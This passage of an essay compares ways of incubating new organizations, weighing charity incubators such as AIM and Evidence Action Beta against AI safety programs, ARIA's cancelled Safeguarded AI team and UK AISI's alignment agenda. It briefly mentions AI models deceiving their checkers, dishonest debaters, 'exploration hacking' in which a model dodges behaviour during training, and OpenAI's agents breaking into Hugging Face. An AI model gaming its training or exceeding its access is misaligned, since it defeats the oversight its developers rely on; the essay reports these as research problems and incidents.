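Mehta also regrets refusing to estimate how much Coordinal would reduce the risk from AI. Mehta thought such numbers were meaningless, but now believes that making them up would have helped with funders. A commenter replied that this was the wrong lesson, because there is no reason to think made-up numbers are accurate enough to act on. CE's founders can avoid choosing between made-up numbers and none, because they inherit a cost-effectiveness model, and at least some of its numbers come from trials.

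Mehta had earlier told Catalyze that it was impossible to imagine Coordinal existing without the program. That was probably true, so the program probably did cause an organization to start. But the case is also a good reason not to count a launch as a success. By May 2026, one of the three organizations that Catalyze had highlighted a year earlier had shut down. Much of its code was unused, though its founder had learned a great deal.

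### What the first Generator residents built

Kairos and Constellation jointly ran the first Generator Residency in the summer of 2026. It brought 27 people to Berkeley for three months, all generalists who organize, recruit and manage rather than mainly doing research.

More than half of the residents with listed projects were trying to bring people into AI safety or connect those already there. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organized a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a career change. Chanden Climaco arranged a weekend for 40 of the world's best debaters. Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis designed the Longitude DC Intensive, eight days in Washington for technical people interested in policy. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a shared directory of people who have gone through the field's training programs.

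Others spent the summer working in existing organizations. Matt Handzel was chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting a new organization, and Andrew Wei worked on recruiting and strategy at METR, which evaluates AI models. A few built research tools, including Matthew Kenney, who made a platform for interviewing AI models about their welfare.

Generator is thus mainly a program for projects, and the number of organizations it founded is not a fair measure of it. At least two of its projects were still going in the fall. Larkin's map of November 4, which includes only operating programs, lists the Longitude DC Intensive and M3 as products of the residency. M3 had changed from a matching platform for people in AI security, as it was described in the summer, to a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Two or three months is too short to show that either will last. The directory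 has also survived in a different form, because Kairos has made it the first big project of a new team.

The rest of the evidence on Generator consists of plans and attendance. The value of a workshop that 40 talented people attend depends on how many of them go on to do useful work they wouldn't have done otherwise. Kairos has tried to measure this for its older programs, and counted about 80 people who later took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. It checked each one by hand, but acknowledges that it's harder to know how many would have taken such jobs anyway.

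### Kairos Labs

In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. Part of the money will pay for Kairos Labs, an incubator due to open in early 2027. Kairos had three employees in January and twelve when it announced the funding.

Kairos thinks that existing incubators, including Catalyze, BlueDot's and Halcyon, leave out founders with non-technical projects who know the field well and care about its mission. It wants to give these founders close support and make a new nonprofit much easier to run. Mehta would have welcomed such help with running Coordinal, which involved setting up a company, arranging payroll and taxes, and drafting agreements for each departing partner. Mehta now wonders whether it would have been better not to have an organization, and instead to have independent funding and a loose affiliation with an organization run by someone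 else.

Kairos says the field is short of people who can carry out new projects, which suggests it won't mainly be looking for people with new ideas. It hasn't said who will choose the projects, but some of the ideas may come from its staff, since it promises "strategic input" and is starting its own team to take on short-lived opportunities.

Some ideas may also come indirectly from Coefficient Giving, which Kairos credits with substantially shaping the strategy behind its new plans. Coefficient Giving supports AIM, publishes a list of initiatives it wants, and turned down Coordinal. Luthien and others found money elsewhere, so Mehta exaggerated in complaining that an AI safety nonprofit effectively has one big funder to convince. But a founder who is free to choose any idea still needs one that somebody will fund.

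## Can the idea be chosen in advance when the problem is poorly understood?

Mehta's quick scoring table couldn't show that AI companies' own tools would soon do much of what Coordinal set out to build. CE's researchers would have spent far longer on the question, but they might not have done better, because the answer depended on how quickly AI would improve, which they couldn't have learned from any study.

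Recruiting founders for an idea chosen in advance makes sense under four conditions. Researchers must be able to judge the idea's value before anyone tries it, and to explain it well enough for someone else to carry it out. Results must come soon enough for the founders to correct mistakes, and failure must do little harm beyond wasted time and money. Vaccination reminders and flour fortification roughly meet these conditions. Much of AI safety doesn't, though some parts come much closer than others.

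### From lead paint to alignment theory

| | Campaign for lead paint laws | Training for AI policy careers | New alignment research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers judge its value in advance? | Mostly | Partly | Hardly |
| Can they hand it over? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Do results come soon? | New laws and paint tests, sometimes within a year | Jobs within a year or two, influence much later | Papers, but no agreed test of whether they help |
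| Does failure do little harm? | Usually | Usually, with some risk to the field's reputation | Not always |

LEEP's idea is a good example of one that meets the conditions. Lead harms children, and a laboratory can measure how much lead is in a can of paint before and after a law takes effect. The researchers had to guess whether a small charity could get such laws passed, but LEEP's founders had an answer from Malawi within eight months. If they had failed, children there would have been no worse off than before. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee success. The Maternal Health Initiative had to close even though its idea had better evidence than most, but its founders could find out that the idea didn't work.

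A program that prepares people for careers in AI policy is harder to judge. A researcher can use similar programs to estimate what it costs to get one more person into a policy job. But the value of that job depends on which policies the person goes on to support, and experts disagree about which policies would help. Still, the idea isn't hard to hand over to founders. Rethink Priorities gave it to two people who had never worked together, and their project seems to have lasted. The main danger is probably that a badly run program sends poorly prepared people into government offices and makes officials less willing to listen to those who come after them.

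Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. An agenda in this field is a set of linked questions and an explanation of why answering them would make AI safer. Researchers often don't accept each other's explanations. *Disagreements about alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for work to build agreement on whether a given agenda, if it succeeded, would meaningfully help to align a highly capable AI. By contrast, people who campaign against lead paint rarely have to argue about whether less lead in paint would be an improvement.

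Researchers don't agree on what counts as alignment research. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo proposes defining it by its focus on worst-case misbehavior and on the science of AI cognition. A commenter on the post preferred to define it by the researcher's goals, as work mainly intended to find out how to make AIs aligned. The commenter's definition may be sensible, but a funder can't use it to judge which well-intentioned work will be useful.

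Agendas also go out of date. Gavin, who helped compile a 2023 survey of the field, had been warned on entering it that alignment was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it had no shared concepts and methods to build on. Five years later, the agendas that people were actively working on had changed completely. An incubator that had recommended the best agenda at the start of that period would have been recruiting founders for something that hardly anyone still pursued. (Some agendas may have disappeared because people tried them and learned from the results, which would be a success of a kind.)

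Feedback is also scarce, as Snodin found. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* warns that the field's main source of feedback is other researchers, whom newcomers usually don't know. One remedy is to work under somebody experienced. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* points out that a student learns from a finished project about once every six months, while a good mentor can comment on a new idea every week. But the student is then learning from the mentor's predictions, which may be wrong. The piece therefore advises students to learn to predict the judgment of as many good researchers as possible, not only their supervisor's.

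Failure can also do harm. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* expected that encouraging young people to start AI safety organizations would mostly produce companies that sell training environments to the big AI developers, and guessed that this would make things worse. The post's author knew of only two such companies, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. The commenter replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would follow. On these numbers, harm is a real possibility but not the usual outcome.

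### Different kinds of gaps

When people say that AI safety is missing an organization, they may mean different kinds of gaps. If nobody runs a training course for officials or helps new nonprofits with payroll, the gap is in talent or services, and if nobody is campaigning for a law that experts already want, it is in policy. For these gaps, someone can describe what the new staff would do in their first month. But if nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is deceiving the people who check it, the gap is in understanding, and the new staff would have to begin by working out what to do.

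CE's method suits the gaps in services, talent and policy much better. This probably helps explain why so many projects from AI safety programs recruit people, train them or introduce them to each other. These projects may well be useful, but the fact that incubators can launch them isn't evidence that the field needs them most.

The categories overlap. Tamper-proof chips require new technology, but engineers know their goal and can pay someone to try to break a prototype. A policy gap can also involve a gap in understanding. LEEP could ask governments to adopt limits on lead that other countries already had, while campaigners on advanced AI may first have to work out what a good law would require.

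### Can someone else carry out a research agenda?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has made the most detailed case that outsiders can take on alignment problems. In May 2025 it described how its alignment team divides a large agenda into smaller problems. The team sketches a "safety case", a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe, and looks for steps that nobody can yet justify. It then tries to turn each unjustified step into a well-defined problem in an existing field and to fund people from that field to solve it.

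One of the sketches is about debate, a proposed way of training AI systems through a game that honest and accurate answers are supposed to win. A developer who relied on this method would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the system to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers.
- The system will behave in much the same way once people are using it.
- Being right most of the time is safe enough.

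Each claim leads to narrower questions. For instance, a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need an impossibly long time to find the flaw. A theoretical computer scientist can look for rules that prevent this without deciding whether debate is the best route to safe AI.

UK AISI thinks that most of the questions in its sketch can be understood separately and solved in any order. It estimates that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only existing problems. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announces the first grants from its Alignment Project, to 60 projects in eight countries. In one project, according to UK AISI, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives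 to controlling AI systems.

However, UK AISI admits that many of the problems on its list are not yet concrete enough to work on. A commenter who didn't expect debate to succeed still thought its subproblems would be broadly useful, but worried that some, such as how to deal with systematic mistakes by the people who judge the debates, could grow to the size of the whole alignment problem. The team replied with a more precise version of this problem, which is to assume that people are wrong about some unknown small share of questions and look for a form of debate that reports uncertainty whenever errors on that share could change the answer.

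Other researchers think the hard part is getting from a vague worry to a precise question. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical work, while people are still needed to judge whether a precise question captures the original concern and whether it matters. Africa doesn't expect that need to go away within 18 months. On this view, value is shifting from people who can carry out someone else's plan to people who can write a good one.

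*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* goes further and denies that there is any standard way of doing the work. It says the few people who do real alignment research all go about it differently, so a newcomer will be "forging [their] own path". A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* similarly complained that people who join someone else's effort tend to slip into easier problems that turn out to be useless. The post's author disagreed that good ideas are scarce and named several agendas that could absorb more people, including AI control and methods for overseeing capable systems.

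The two sides could agree that other people can help answer a question once someone has stated it precisely, but they disagree about how many of the important questions have been stated that precisely. Even if UK AISI is right about its subproblems, it doesn't follow that an incubator can hand a founder a whole research organization. A mathematician with a grant can solve one problem while UK AISI takes care of the overall plan, but a founder has to decide which problem to work on next, whom to hire and when to give up. Another commenter on the post argued that leaders therefore need their own "strategic map", especially because no market will correct them.

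This is also a problem for the incubator's staff, who have to choose the ideas or at least the founders. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation published by Chen, Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong said he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the field themselves. CE has often done well with researchers who were new to a subject, but those researchers had trials to learn from. In alignment, the staff would need to know the research well to judge an agenda, and people who know it that well may prefer to do research themselves.

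### An £18 million agenda

The closest thing to a test of assigned agendas comes from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program aimed to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. The plan needed a new organization to do the machine learning, and ARIA's *TA2* invited people to help found it with a single £18 million grant. ARIA had already set the technical goals. The organization would develop AI that could turn human knowledge into formal models of the world, draw reliable conclusions from them, check whether a plan was safe, and train AI agents to act within those limits. The founders would propose its structure, governance and hiring plan.

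Rather than commit the money immediately, ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The call for the main grant was dated June 25, 2025. By late November, ARIA had canceled it without choosing a team.

David Dalrymple, who directed the program, gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities he wanted would soon appear without a dedicated team. He told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody, and one of them suggested stopping at once. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modeling and for checking software and other systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's rewritten plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that countries had become less likely to agree in time to require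 such safety checks for powerful AI.

ARIA cancelled less than two years after publishing its original plan in early 2024, which shows how quickly a detailed plan by a well-informed funder can lose its value. Choosing in stages kept the loss fairly small, since ARIA avoided paying £18 million for work it no longer wanted, but several teams had spent months planning an organization that was never created. The cancellation doesn't show whether founders would have carried out ARIA's agenda well, because none of them got the chance.

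Nora Ammann did take over the program as a whole, as ARIA announced, and Dalrymple became an adviser. She had already worked with him as the program's technical specialist, so she had far more time to absorb his thinking than CE's founders get with a report. Manifund's *Founder in Residence* also proposes working closely with founders, partly because some of its ideas need a lot of background knowledge.

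### When researchers find their own agendas

If an agenda is hard to hand over, an incubator could ask people to develop their own. Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried this in 2022 with a program called Refine. Conjecture hoped to produce researchers with radically different agendas, and looked for resourceful people who thought in unusual ways.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants in the first cohort met that standard. Two were pursuing their own research, but along fairly established lines, and another was still developing an idea. One had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. All five said they would highly recommend the program, and together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum.

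The organizer blamed some of this on execution. Refine had advertised mostly to people already close to the field, and it should have started by teaching participants what was known and having them look for flaws in it. The standard was also harsh, since most good research builds on existing work. But the organizer had come to doubt the goal too. Training people to find new agendas left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, for somebody else to answer later. Conjecture planned no second cohort.

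Five people are too few to show that the approach can't work, but Refine suggests that founders won't necessarily be able to answer a difficult question just because an incubator leaves it to them.

### AIM's frontier problems

AIM has now moved away from finished ideas in animal welfare, a field where it has far more experience. For its 2027 animal welfare round, it will mostly recommend "frontier problems", large problems that look solvable but have no obvious ready-made solution. AIM explained in an August 2026 post that animal welfare has far fewer well-tested programs than global health, and that existing groups already pursue most of them. The best known are the campaigns to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Charity Entrepreneurship notes that the cage-free share of American eggs rose from about 4% to 45% in a decade, but says that few similarly promising ideas are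 ready to follow.

AIM's researchers are assessing more than 100 problems on five criteria:

- how much good a solution could do
- whether the economics would allow a cost-effective program
- how strong the underlying evidence is
- whether the companies, officials and others involved are likely to help or resist
- whether there are already several plausible solutions to test

They hadn't finished when applications opened, but the program's page lists five leading candidates.

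| Area | What a charity might do |
|---|---|
| Welfare technology | Get large Asian egg producers to identify male embryos before they hatch, so that hatcheries don't kill the chicks |
| Basic welfare research | Fund studies of which changes on farms would help chickens or young fish most, paying researchers as they reach agreed milestones |
| Talent | Place experienced people from industry in animal charities, or train managers |
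| Neglected animals | Start a welfare organization for honeybees |
| Humane breeding | Persuade the few companies that supply most farmed animals to breed chickens without chronic leg and heart problems |

These candidates differ in how much is left to discover. The technology for sexing embryos already exists and European producers are adopting it, so the founders would mainly need to find out what would persuade producers in Asia to do the same. The founders of a honeybee charity would first have to learn what bees need and who could provide it. The talent charities resemble the AI policy program in that their design is still open, even though AIM has launched a careers charity before.

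The core program runs for nine weeks, from February 1 to April 5, 2027. At the end, instead of asking for seed money, teams will submit a plan for exploring their problem. They then have three months, until July 5, to meet people in the industry, compare possible approaches and choose one to pilot. AIM will keep paying their stipends and will add a grant for costs such as flights, contractors and materials. At the end of this phase, teams will request the usual seed grant. Teams that already know what they want to do can ask for the money sooner.

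AIM has also added an optional stay in San Francisco, timed to overlap with two conferences, so that founders can test their early ideas with donors and experts while the ideas are still easy to change. Aaron Boddy, a co-founder of Shrimp Welfare Project, is helping to run the round. His charity now supplies stunning equipment to dozens of producers in nine countries, and estimates that this reduces suffering at the end of life for 6.5 billion shrimp a year. Boddy hadn't thought much about shrimp before he joined CE's program in 2021. His success shows that newcomers can find good solutions in an unfamiliar field, but he did this under the old format, so it isn't evidence for the new one.

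The change is partly about recruitment. *Charity Entrepreneurship is bottlenecked by a lack of great animal founders* (Williamson and Farestvedt, September 2025) reported that AIM had four new animal charities ready to launch but expected trouble finding founders. AIM now suspects that many talented people never applied because working out the solution is the part of starting an organization that excites them most. By May 2026, AIM was seeing more strong applicants for animal charities, and it said the field needed outsiders because people within it tended to rely on the same few methods. Open problems may attract more of these outsiders, even if the researchers could have written finished plans.

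*With the influx of new funding, don't hunt for new problems*, a post of May 2026, urges donors to stop known suffering before they search for new problems, citing farmed insects, rabbits with feet cut by wire cages, and fish fed alive to other animals. The post also calls for a lot of new effort to help neglected animals, so its practical disagreement with AIM may be small. AIM already has more than 100 problems to choose from and is mainly asking founders to find solutions.

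AIM will still offer some finished ideas, and a founder's preference won't affect their application. There are no results yet. They could eventually allow a comparison between the two methods, but founders will choose which method to use, so a difference in results might come from the founders rather than the method.

### When is exploration worth paying for?

An example can show when an exploration phase like AIM's saves money. Suppose it costs $170,000 to launch a charity and $40,000 to explore an idea first. Exploration keeps 90% of the good ideas and removes 80% of the bad ones. The costs are plausible for AIM, but the percentages are made up.

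If 10 of 100 ideas are good, launching all 100 costs $17 million, or $1.7 million per success. Exploring all 100 first costs $4 million and leaves nine good ideas and 18 bad ones. Launching those 27 costs another $4.59 million, so the total is $8.59 million for nine successes, or about $950,000 each. The table gives the cost per success in this case and others, including one where exploration is useless because it drops half of the good ideas and half of the bad.

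| Share of ideas that are good | No exploration | Useful exploration | Useless exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $283,000 | $269,000 | $417,000 |
| 10% | $1.7 million | about $950,000 | $2.5 million |

When most ideas are good, exploration saves only about 5%. When few are, it saves 44%. More generally, it saves money if

E < L × (1 − g) × (k − b)

where E is the cost of exploring an idea, L is the cost of a launch, g is the share of ideas that are good, k is the share of good ideas that exploration keeps, and b is the share of bad ideas that slip through. With the numbers above, exploration pays if fewer than about 66% of the ideas are good. If it can't tell good ideas from bad, k equals b and the right-hand side is zero, so it never pays.

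Exploration is therefore most useful when an idea is doubtful but easy to test. In three months, a team can visit hatcheries, ask what would make them buy a machine and find out whether the price is realistic. A team with a new alignment agenda could spend the same three months reading papers and collecting conflicting opinions. The agenda might well be more doubtful than the egg project, but the team would learn less about it.

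The example leaves out two things that matter to AIM. First, if good founders are scarcer than money, the number of successes may matter more than the cost of each, and exploration reduces that number from ten to nine unless the teams that drop their ideas can start again with better ones. Second, a team in the example either keeps its idea or gives up, while AIM hopes that teams will replace a poor approach with a better one to the same problem.

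AIM may depend heavily on that second possibility. In the example, only 62% of teams continue when most ideas are good, and 27% when few are. Yet AIM still advertises on the page for the new round that about 95% of projects get seed funding. If nearly every team gets funded after exploring, the exploration will have stopped few bad projects, and the extra months will be worthwhile only if they lead teams to better solutions.

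### Someone still has to choose the problem

One could object that AIM still depends on its own judgment as much as before, only at an earlier stage. Researchers could pick the wrong problem instead of the wrong charity, and three months of exploring solutions might not reveal the mistake. Funders have the same difficulty. UK AISI's list of research areas describes some in more detail than others, and UK AISI warns readers that the difference in detail mostly reflects what its team and collaborators have worked on, not which areas are most important.

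Choosing a problem usually takes less knowledge than choosing a solution. AIM can be confident that killing billions of male chicks is bad without knowing whether an Indonesian hatchery would buy new equipment. If the founders' first approach fails, they can try another on the same problem. A funder can also welcome projects on problems it hasn't listed, as UK AISI does.

This is a good reply for animal welfare, though AIM can't judge a problem entirely separately from its solutions, because its criteria include whether funders, companies or consumers will pay to solve the problem. A company that pays for a new machine gives the founders some evidence that the machine is useful to it, but a donor's willingness to pay may only show that the donor and AIM's researchers think alike.

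The reply is weaker for alignment, where the description of a problem often depends on a theory that other researchers reject. One problem on UK AISI's list is "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain behavior during training so that training can't reinforce it. How much this matters depends on what future models are like and how developers train them. After working through the debate sketch, a member of UK AISI's team said exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than they had thought. They had to do some of the research before they could tell how important the problem was, and an incubator choosing problems in advance would lack that knowledge.

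## When is a new organization better than a project inside an existing one?

When an incubator finds a real gap, a funder can pay an existing organization to fill it instead of starting a new one. The existing organization already has staff, accounts and contacts. Sometimes a new organization and an existing one both do the work. Healthy Futures Global, from CE's 2023 cohort, helps governments test pregnant women for syphilis. Evidence Action, a large charity that GiveWell has funded for years, does the same in Liberia through a program that came out of its in-house incubator.

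### The case for starting fresh

Kagel told Coefficient Giving that a new organization often does more good when the area is neglected or the program is untried. Its staff can concentrate on one goal, while a team inside a larger charity has to work with systems and values suited to other work. A small organization can also take risks and correct mistakes quickly, because its staff don't have to go through a chain of command or compete with other departments for money. It may also draw donors and talented people to a neglected subject, whereas a small part of a bigger project might go unnoticed.

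When Ansh was starting, people asked why existing organizations didn't expand kangaroo care instead. AIM had found that training nurses and supplying equipment was more cost-effective than setting up entire wards, so Ansh could begin with the cheaper model.

Kagel acknowledges that an established organization can be better if a pilot needs a lot of money at the start or depends on influencing people who are hard to reach. The second condition seems to fit the Center for Effective Aid Policy, whose founders had no contacts in the aid agencies. But LEEP was also new and had to persuade governments, so the exception can't apply to all policy work.

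Independence is another reason for a separate organization, and it matters more in AI safety than in most of global health. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). People outside the company would have had less reason to believe an investigation by OpenAI's own staff, even if it had been equally good.

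### The case for an existing team

Many AI safety projects don't obviously need a new organization. A new research agenda may only need a few researchers to change what they work on. A think tank already has money, a reputation and contacts, all of which two founders would have to acquire. Snodin's team at Rethink Priorities came to think that some of its ideas belonged in existing organizations, and the team ran one project itself.

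Evidence Action's *2025 in review* gives one figure for how much sharing can save. The charity added iron and folic acid tablets to its school deworming program in Malawi, and having the same teachers hand out both cut costs by 12%. That saving is worthwhile, but a half-hearted team could easily lose more than 12% of a program's value. However, the figure probably leaves out the most useful thing Evidence Action brought, its years of working with Malawi's schools.

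### GiveWell's grant to Evidence Action Beta

GiveWell first looked for charities that already ran excellent programs. Over time it began to choose the program first and then help an organization develop to deliver it, as GiveWell's *Investing in information for greater future impact* explains. In July 2018, GiveWell recommended $5.1 million for Evidence Action Beta, an incubator inside the charity Evidence Action. Charity Entrepreneurship began the same year.

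The reasoning was close to CE's. GiveWell (2018) also thought that the choice of program usually mattered most, and it knew of promising programs that nobody was in a position to expand. It chose Evidence Action partly because the charity already ran two of its top-rated programs, Deworm the World and No Lean Season. (Evidence Action decided to close the second of these less than a year later.)

GiveWell was considering about 15 programs and expected only a third of them to look promising after more research. Evidence Action planned to investigate about 11 for roughly $20,000 each, then pilot six for about $450,000 each. GiveWell wrote down what it expected to happen by December 2023.

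| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| No new top charity | 30% |
| A new top charity, 1–2 times as cost-effective as further spending on the existing ones | 55% |
| A new top charity, more than twice as cost-effective | 10% |
| Results so good that GiveWell would argue publicly that the incubator was extremely cost-effective | 5% |

GiveWell estimated that the grant was about nine times as cost-effective as giving cash, compared with about five times for the Against Malaria Foundation, then its best option for extra money. Most of the value came from the less likely outcomes. GiveWell's existing top charities could already use more money than it had to give, so another charity of the same quality would add little. GiveWell's *A grant to Evidence Action Beta* notes that the grant could also succeed if other funders moved money to the new programs from worse uses.

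### What came of the programs

By the end of 2021, the incubator had launched two programs, iron and folic acid tablets for children in India and syphilis testing in Liberia. It was also testing devices that add chlorine to piped water. This was well short of six pilots, and about 45% of the grant was still unspent. Evidence Action told GiveWell that the water devices had left its staff little time for newer ideas (GiveWell, *Evidence Action Accelerator*, 2022). One idea on its list was a form of kangaroo care, the treatment that Ansh later took to Indian hospitals.

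Kagel seems to be right here about competition inside organizations. When two CE teams take on two ideas, neither has to wait for the other to finish. Evidence Action could have hired more people, though, and GiveWell's next grant of $14 million was partly meant to pay for that. Evidence Action also renamed the incubator the Accelerator, although it still starts new programs.

None of the programs appears to have become a GiveWell top charity. GiveWell's list had the same four names in August 2022 and November 2025, and Evidence Action wasn't among them. On a strict reading, the 30% outcome came true. But GiveWell funded the programs without putting them on the list, so its later estimates are a better guide to how they did. These estimates are multiples of GiveWell's benchmark, and a program now needs to reach about 10 times the benchmark to get funding.

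| Program | Estimate when GiveWell made the grant | Later best guess | Later range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis testing, Liberia (2020) | 14 | 12 | 3–18 |
| Iron and folic acid, India (2022) | 12 | 8 | 2–16 |

In Liberia, the number of women tested rose from about 50,000 in 2021 to about 190,000 in 2024, more than GiveWell had predicted. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on this program assumes that Liberia would have introduced the tests anyway, four years later. It also notes that the first budget left out inflation, one reason the program needed another $1.2 million. When GiveWell recommended that money in April 2024, it thought the overruns had probably pushed the program below its bar for funding, according to its *Evidence Action — Liberia Syphilis Screening and Treatment in Pregnancy Exit Grant*. GiveWell has since concluded that it would probably fund the program again, and it has paid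 Evidence Action $15 million to offer the tests in Cameroon and Zambia.

The Indian results are harder to interpret. In surveys that Evidence Action commissioned, the share of children getting the tablets rose by 34 percentage points in two years. In government data, it rose by 17 points, and by about as much in states that Evidence Action didn't help. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on India gives the government data little weight because their quality is poor. A separate GiveWell analysis rated the same grant at 19 times the benchmark, partly because different staff made different assumptions about what would have happened without it. Coefficient Giving has since reported a further $7.8 million to expand the program to two more states.

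The third program shows a drawback of sharing. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's In-Line Chlorination Program* explains that in Malawi the devices relied mainly on staff who also worked on the charity's older program, Dispensers for Safe Water. In Uganda and Malawi the devices also used the dispensers' monitoring system, which independent surveys later showed had badly overstated how many people used the dispensers. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* reports that early results suggest similar trouble with the piped devices there. A new charity could have designed bad monitoring too, but it wouldn't have inherited this mistake.

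Evidence Action is more confident about its piped-water program in India, for which outside contractors collect the data. Good Ventures' *Evidence Action — Scale-Up of In-Line Chlorination in India* lists a grant of $33.4 million over five years for two states, far more than a two-person charity could sensibly spend.

Neither route is clearly cheaper. Evidence Action spent about $2.8 million of the first grant to launch three programs, or about $930,000 each. AIM spent £3.95 million in a year when it launched nine charities. Even if all of that spending is attributed to the new charities, each cost about £440,000, or perhaps $700,000 with the seed grant added. The comparison is crude, because Evidence Action's programs started much larger and soon received millions more.

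### Does AI safety need more founders?

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, made the best-known case for more founders in November 2025. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that the field gives researchers more status and pay than founders, and better access to offices and advisers, so potential founders do research instead. He also thinks that people who worry about AI tend to be cautious and theoretical, traits that don't suit starting organizations. He admits that many of his claims lack evidence and that, as a founder himself, he has a stake in the argument.

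Kidd's figures come mainly from MATS. Applications from would-be mentors are growing 50% a year, and those from would-be researchers are growing faster still, but the number of working researchers is growing only 25% a year. Kidd wants the field to be 10 to 100 times as large within eight years. At the present rate it would be about six times as large (1.25⁸ ≈ 6). Tenfold growth would require about 33% a year, and hundredfold growth about 78%.

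Kidd blames grantmakers for some of this. He says they have held back young organizations, at times deliberately, for fear that fast growth would lower the field's quality, while the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. He asked funders to invite applications for new organizations and list examples of what they wanted. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind now does almost exactly that.

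The most detailed reply came from a commenter who also wants more organizations but thought the argument weak. The commenter wrote that if the aim is only to employ more people in AI safety, they can join Anthropic, DeepMind or another large organization, which can hire a great many. Kidd answered that a great founder would do more for the field by starting a research group or a training program. Neither offered evidence. Evidence Action's experience slightly supports Kidd's argument, since the charity had money and ideas and still struggled to start several programs at once. But what it lacked was staff, and more founders would help with that only if they brought in people the charity couldn't have hired.

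The two also disagreed about whether programs could keep their standards as they grew. Kidd thought they could, and pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. The commenter replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the selection. The commenter thought the typical MATS participant had become worse, and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd said this was wrong and that participants' technical ability had risen by every measure he had. They could both be partly right if MATS now selects more for technical skill and less for strategic understanding, which founders need more than employees do.

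### What a launch costs besides the grant

A seed grant pays for salaries and travel, but it doesn't show what the founders would have done otherwise. AIM tries to account for those alternatives in its estimates.

The good that founders would have done otherwise can cancel much or all of a new charity's impact. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a charity spends $150,000 in a year and does as much good as $450,000 given to an excellent existing charity, or $3 of good per dollar. If each of its two founders would otherwise have done $100,000 worth of good, the launch adds only $250,000, or about $1.70 per dollar. If each would have done $225,000 worth, it adds nothing. BlueDot, Halcyon and Catalyze report totals for money raised and organizations launched without subtracting what the founders would otherwise have done. The deduction is probably large in AI safety, where a capable founder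 could often have been a capable researcher or grantmaker.

New organizations also compete with existing ones for staff. If the number of AI safety organizations doubled in a year while the number of people grew by 25%, the average team would shrink by more than a third. Some of the new teams might use people better than the old ones did, but the number of launches doesn't measure that.

Evidence Action's 2021 budget added 18% for administrative costs such as finance and human resources, which would be $27,000 on $150,000 of spending. To be cheaper, a new charity would have to register, run payroll and keep its accounts for less than that, including the value of the founders' time. Mehta's experience at Coordinal suggests that this time can be considerable.

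The 18% isn't the full cost of using an existing organization either. In December 2017 GiveWell gave Evidence Action $800,000 to cover a deficit in its operating budget, according to GiveWell's *Evidence Action — General Operating Support* (2018). Four years later the charity was unwilling to grow quickly without extra money for its central staff, and GiveWell began looking for other partners that would grow faster. If an existing organization has reached the limit of its growth, that is a good reason to start a new one.

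A project can also share an existing charity's administration without merging with its team. Under fiscal sponsorship, the charity holds the project's money and handles its paperwork while the project keeps its own leader. Rethink Priorities did this for Condor Camp. This arrangement preserves most of the focus that Kagel values, and a project that fails can close without anyone having to dissolve a charity.

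### Who tells the funder it was wrong?

In some of these cases, the same funder identifies the gap, pays to fill it and decides whether to renew the grant. The founders are best placed to discover that the gap was never important, but they would lose their jobs by saying so.

GiveWell had a closely related worry in 2021, that it was giving Evidence Action so much money that the charity might gain undue influence over GiveWell's decisions. GiveWell also influenced Evidence Action, which judged the incubator's staff partly by whether they found programs that GiveWell would fund. This was a sensible target because GiveWell's standards are demanding, but a team trying to meet a funder's standards is unlikely to discover what is wrong with them.

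Uncovering a mistake can take researchers from outside the program, as it did with Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers. Evidence Action's own checks, including follow-up calls and automatic searches for odd data, missed the problem. Field staff worked alongside the people running the program, and the samples tended to leave out households that had stopped using chlorine. After disappointing results in Kenya, GiveWell paid about $926,000 for researchers with no part in the program to survey households in Uganda and Malawi (GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action* describes the grants). On the new figures, the dispensers in Malawi cost $1,061 per DALY, above Evidence Action's limit of $690, and the organization is closing them over two years.

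GiveWell could pay to get an answer because a surveyor can test water for chlorine. *Two Skillsets You Need to Launch an Impactful AI Safety (or EA) Project* (Brinkman and plex, 2026) warns founders that they can't directly measure whether they have reduced the risk from AI until it is too late to use the information. A second opinion on an AI safety project would have to come from other experts, many of whom share the funder's assumptions.

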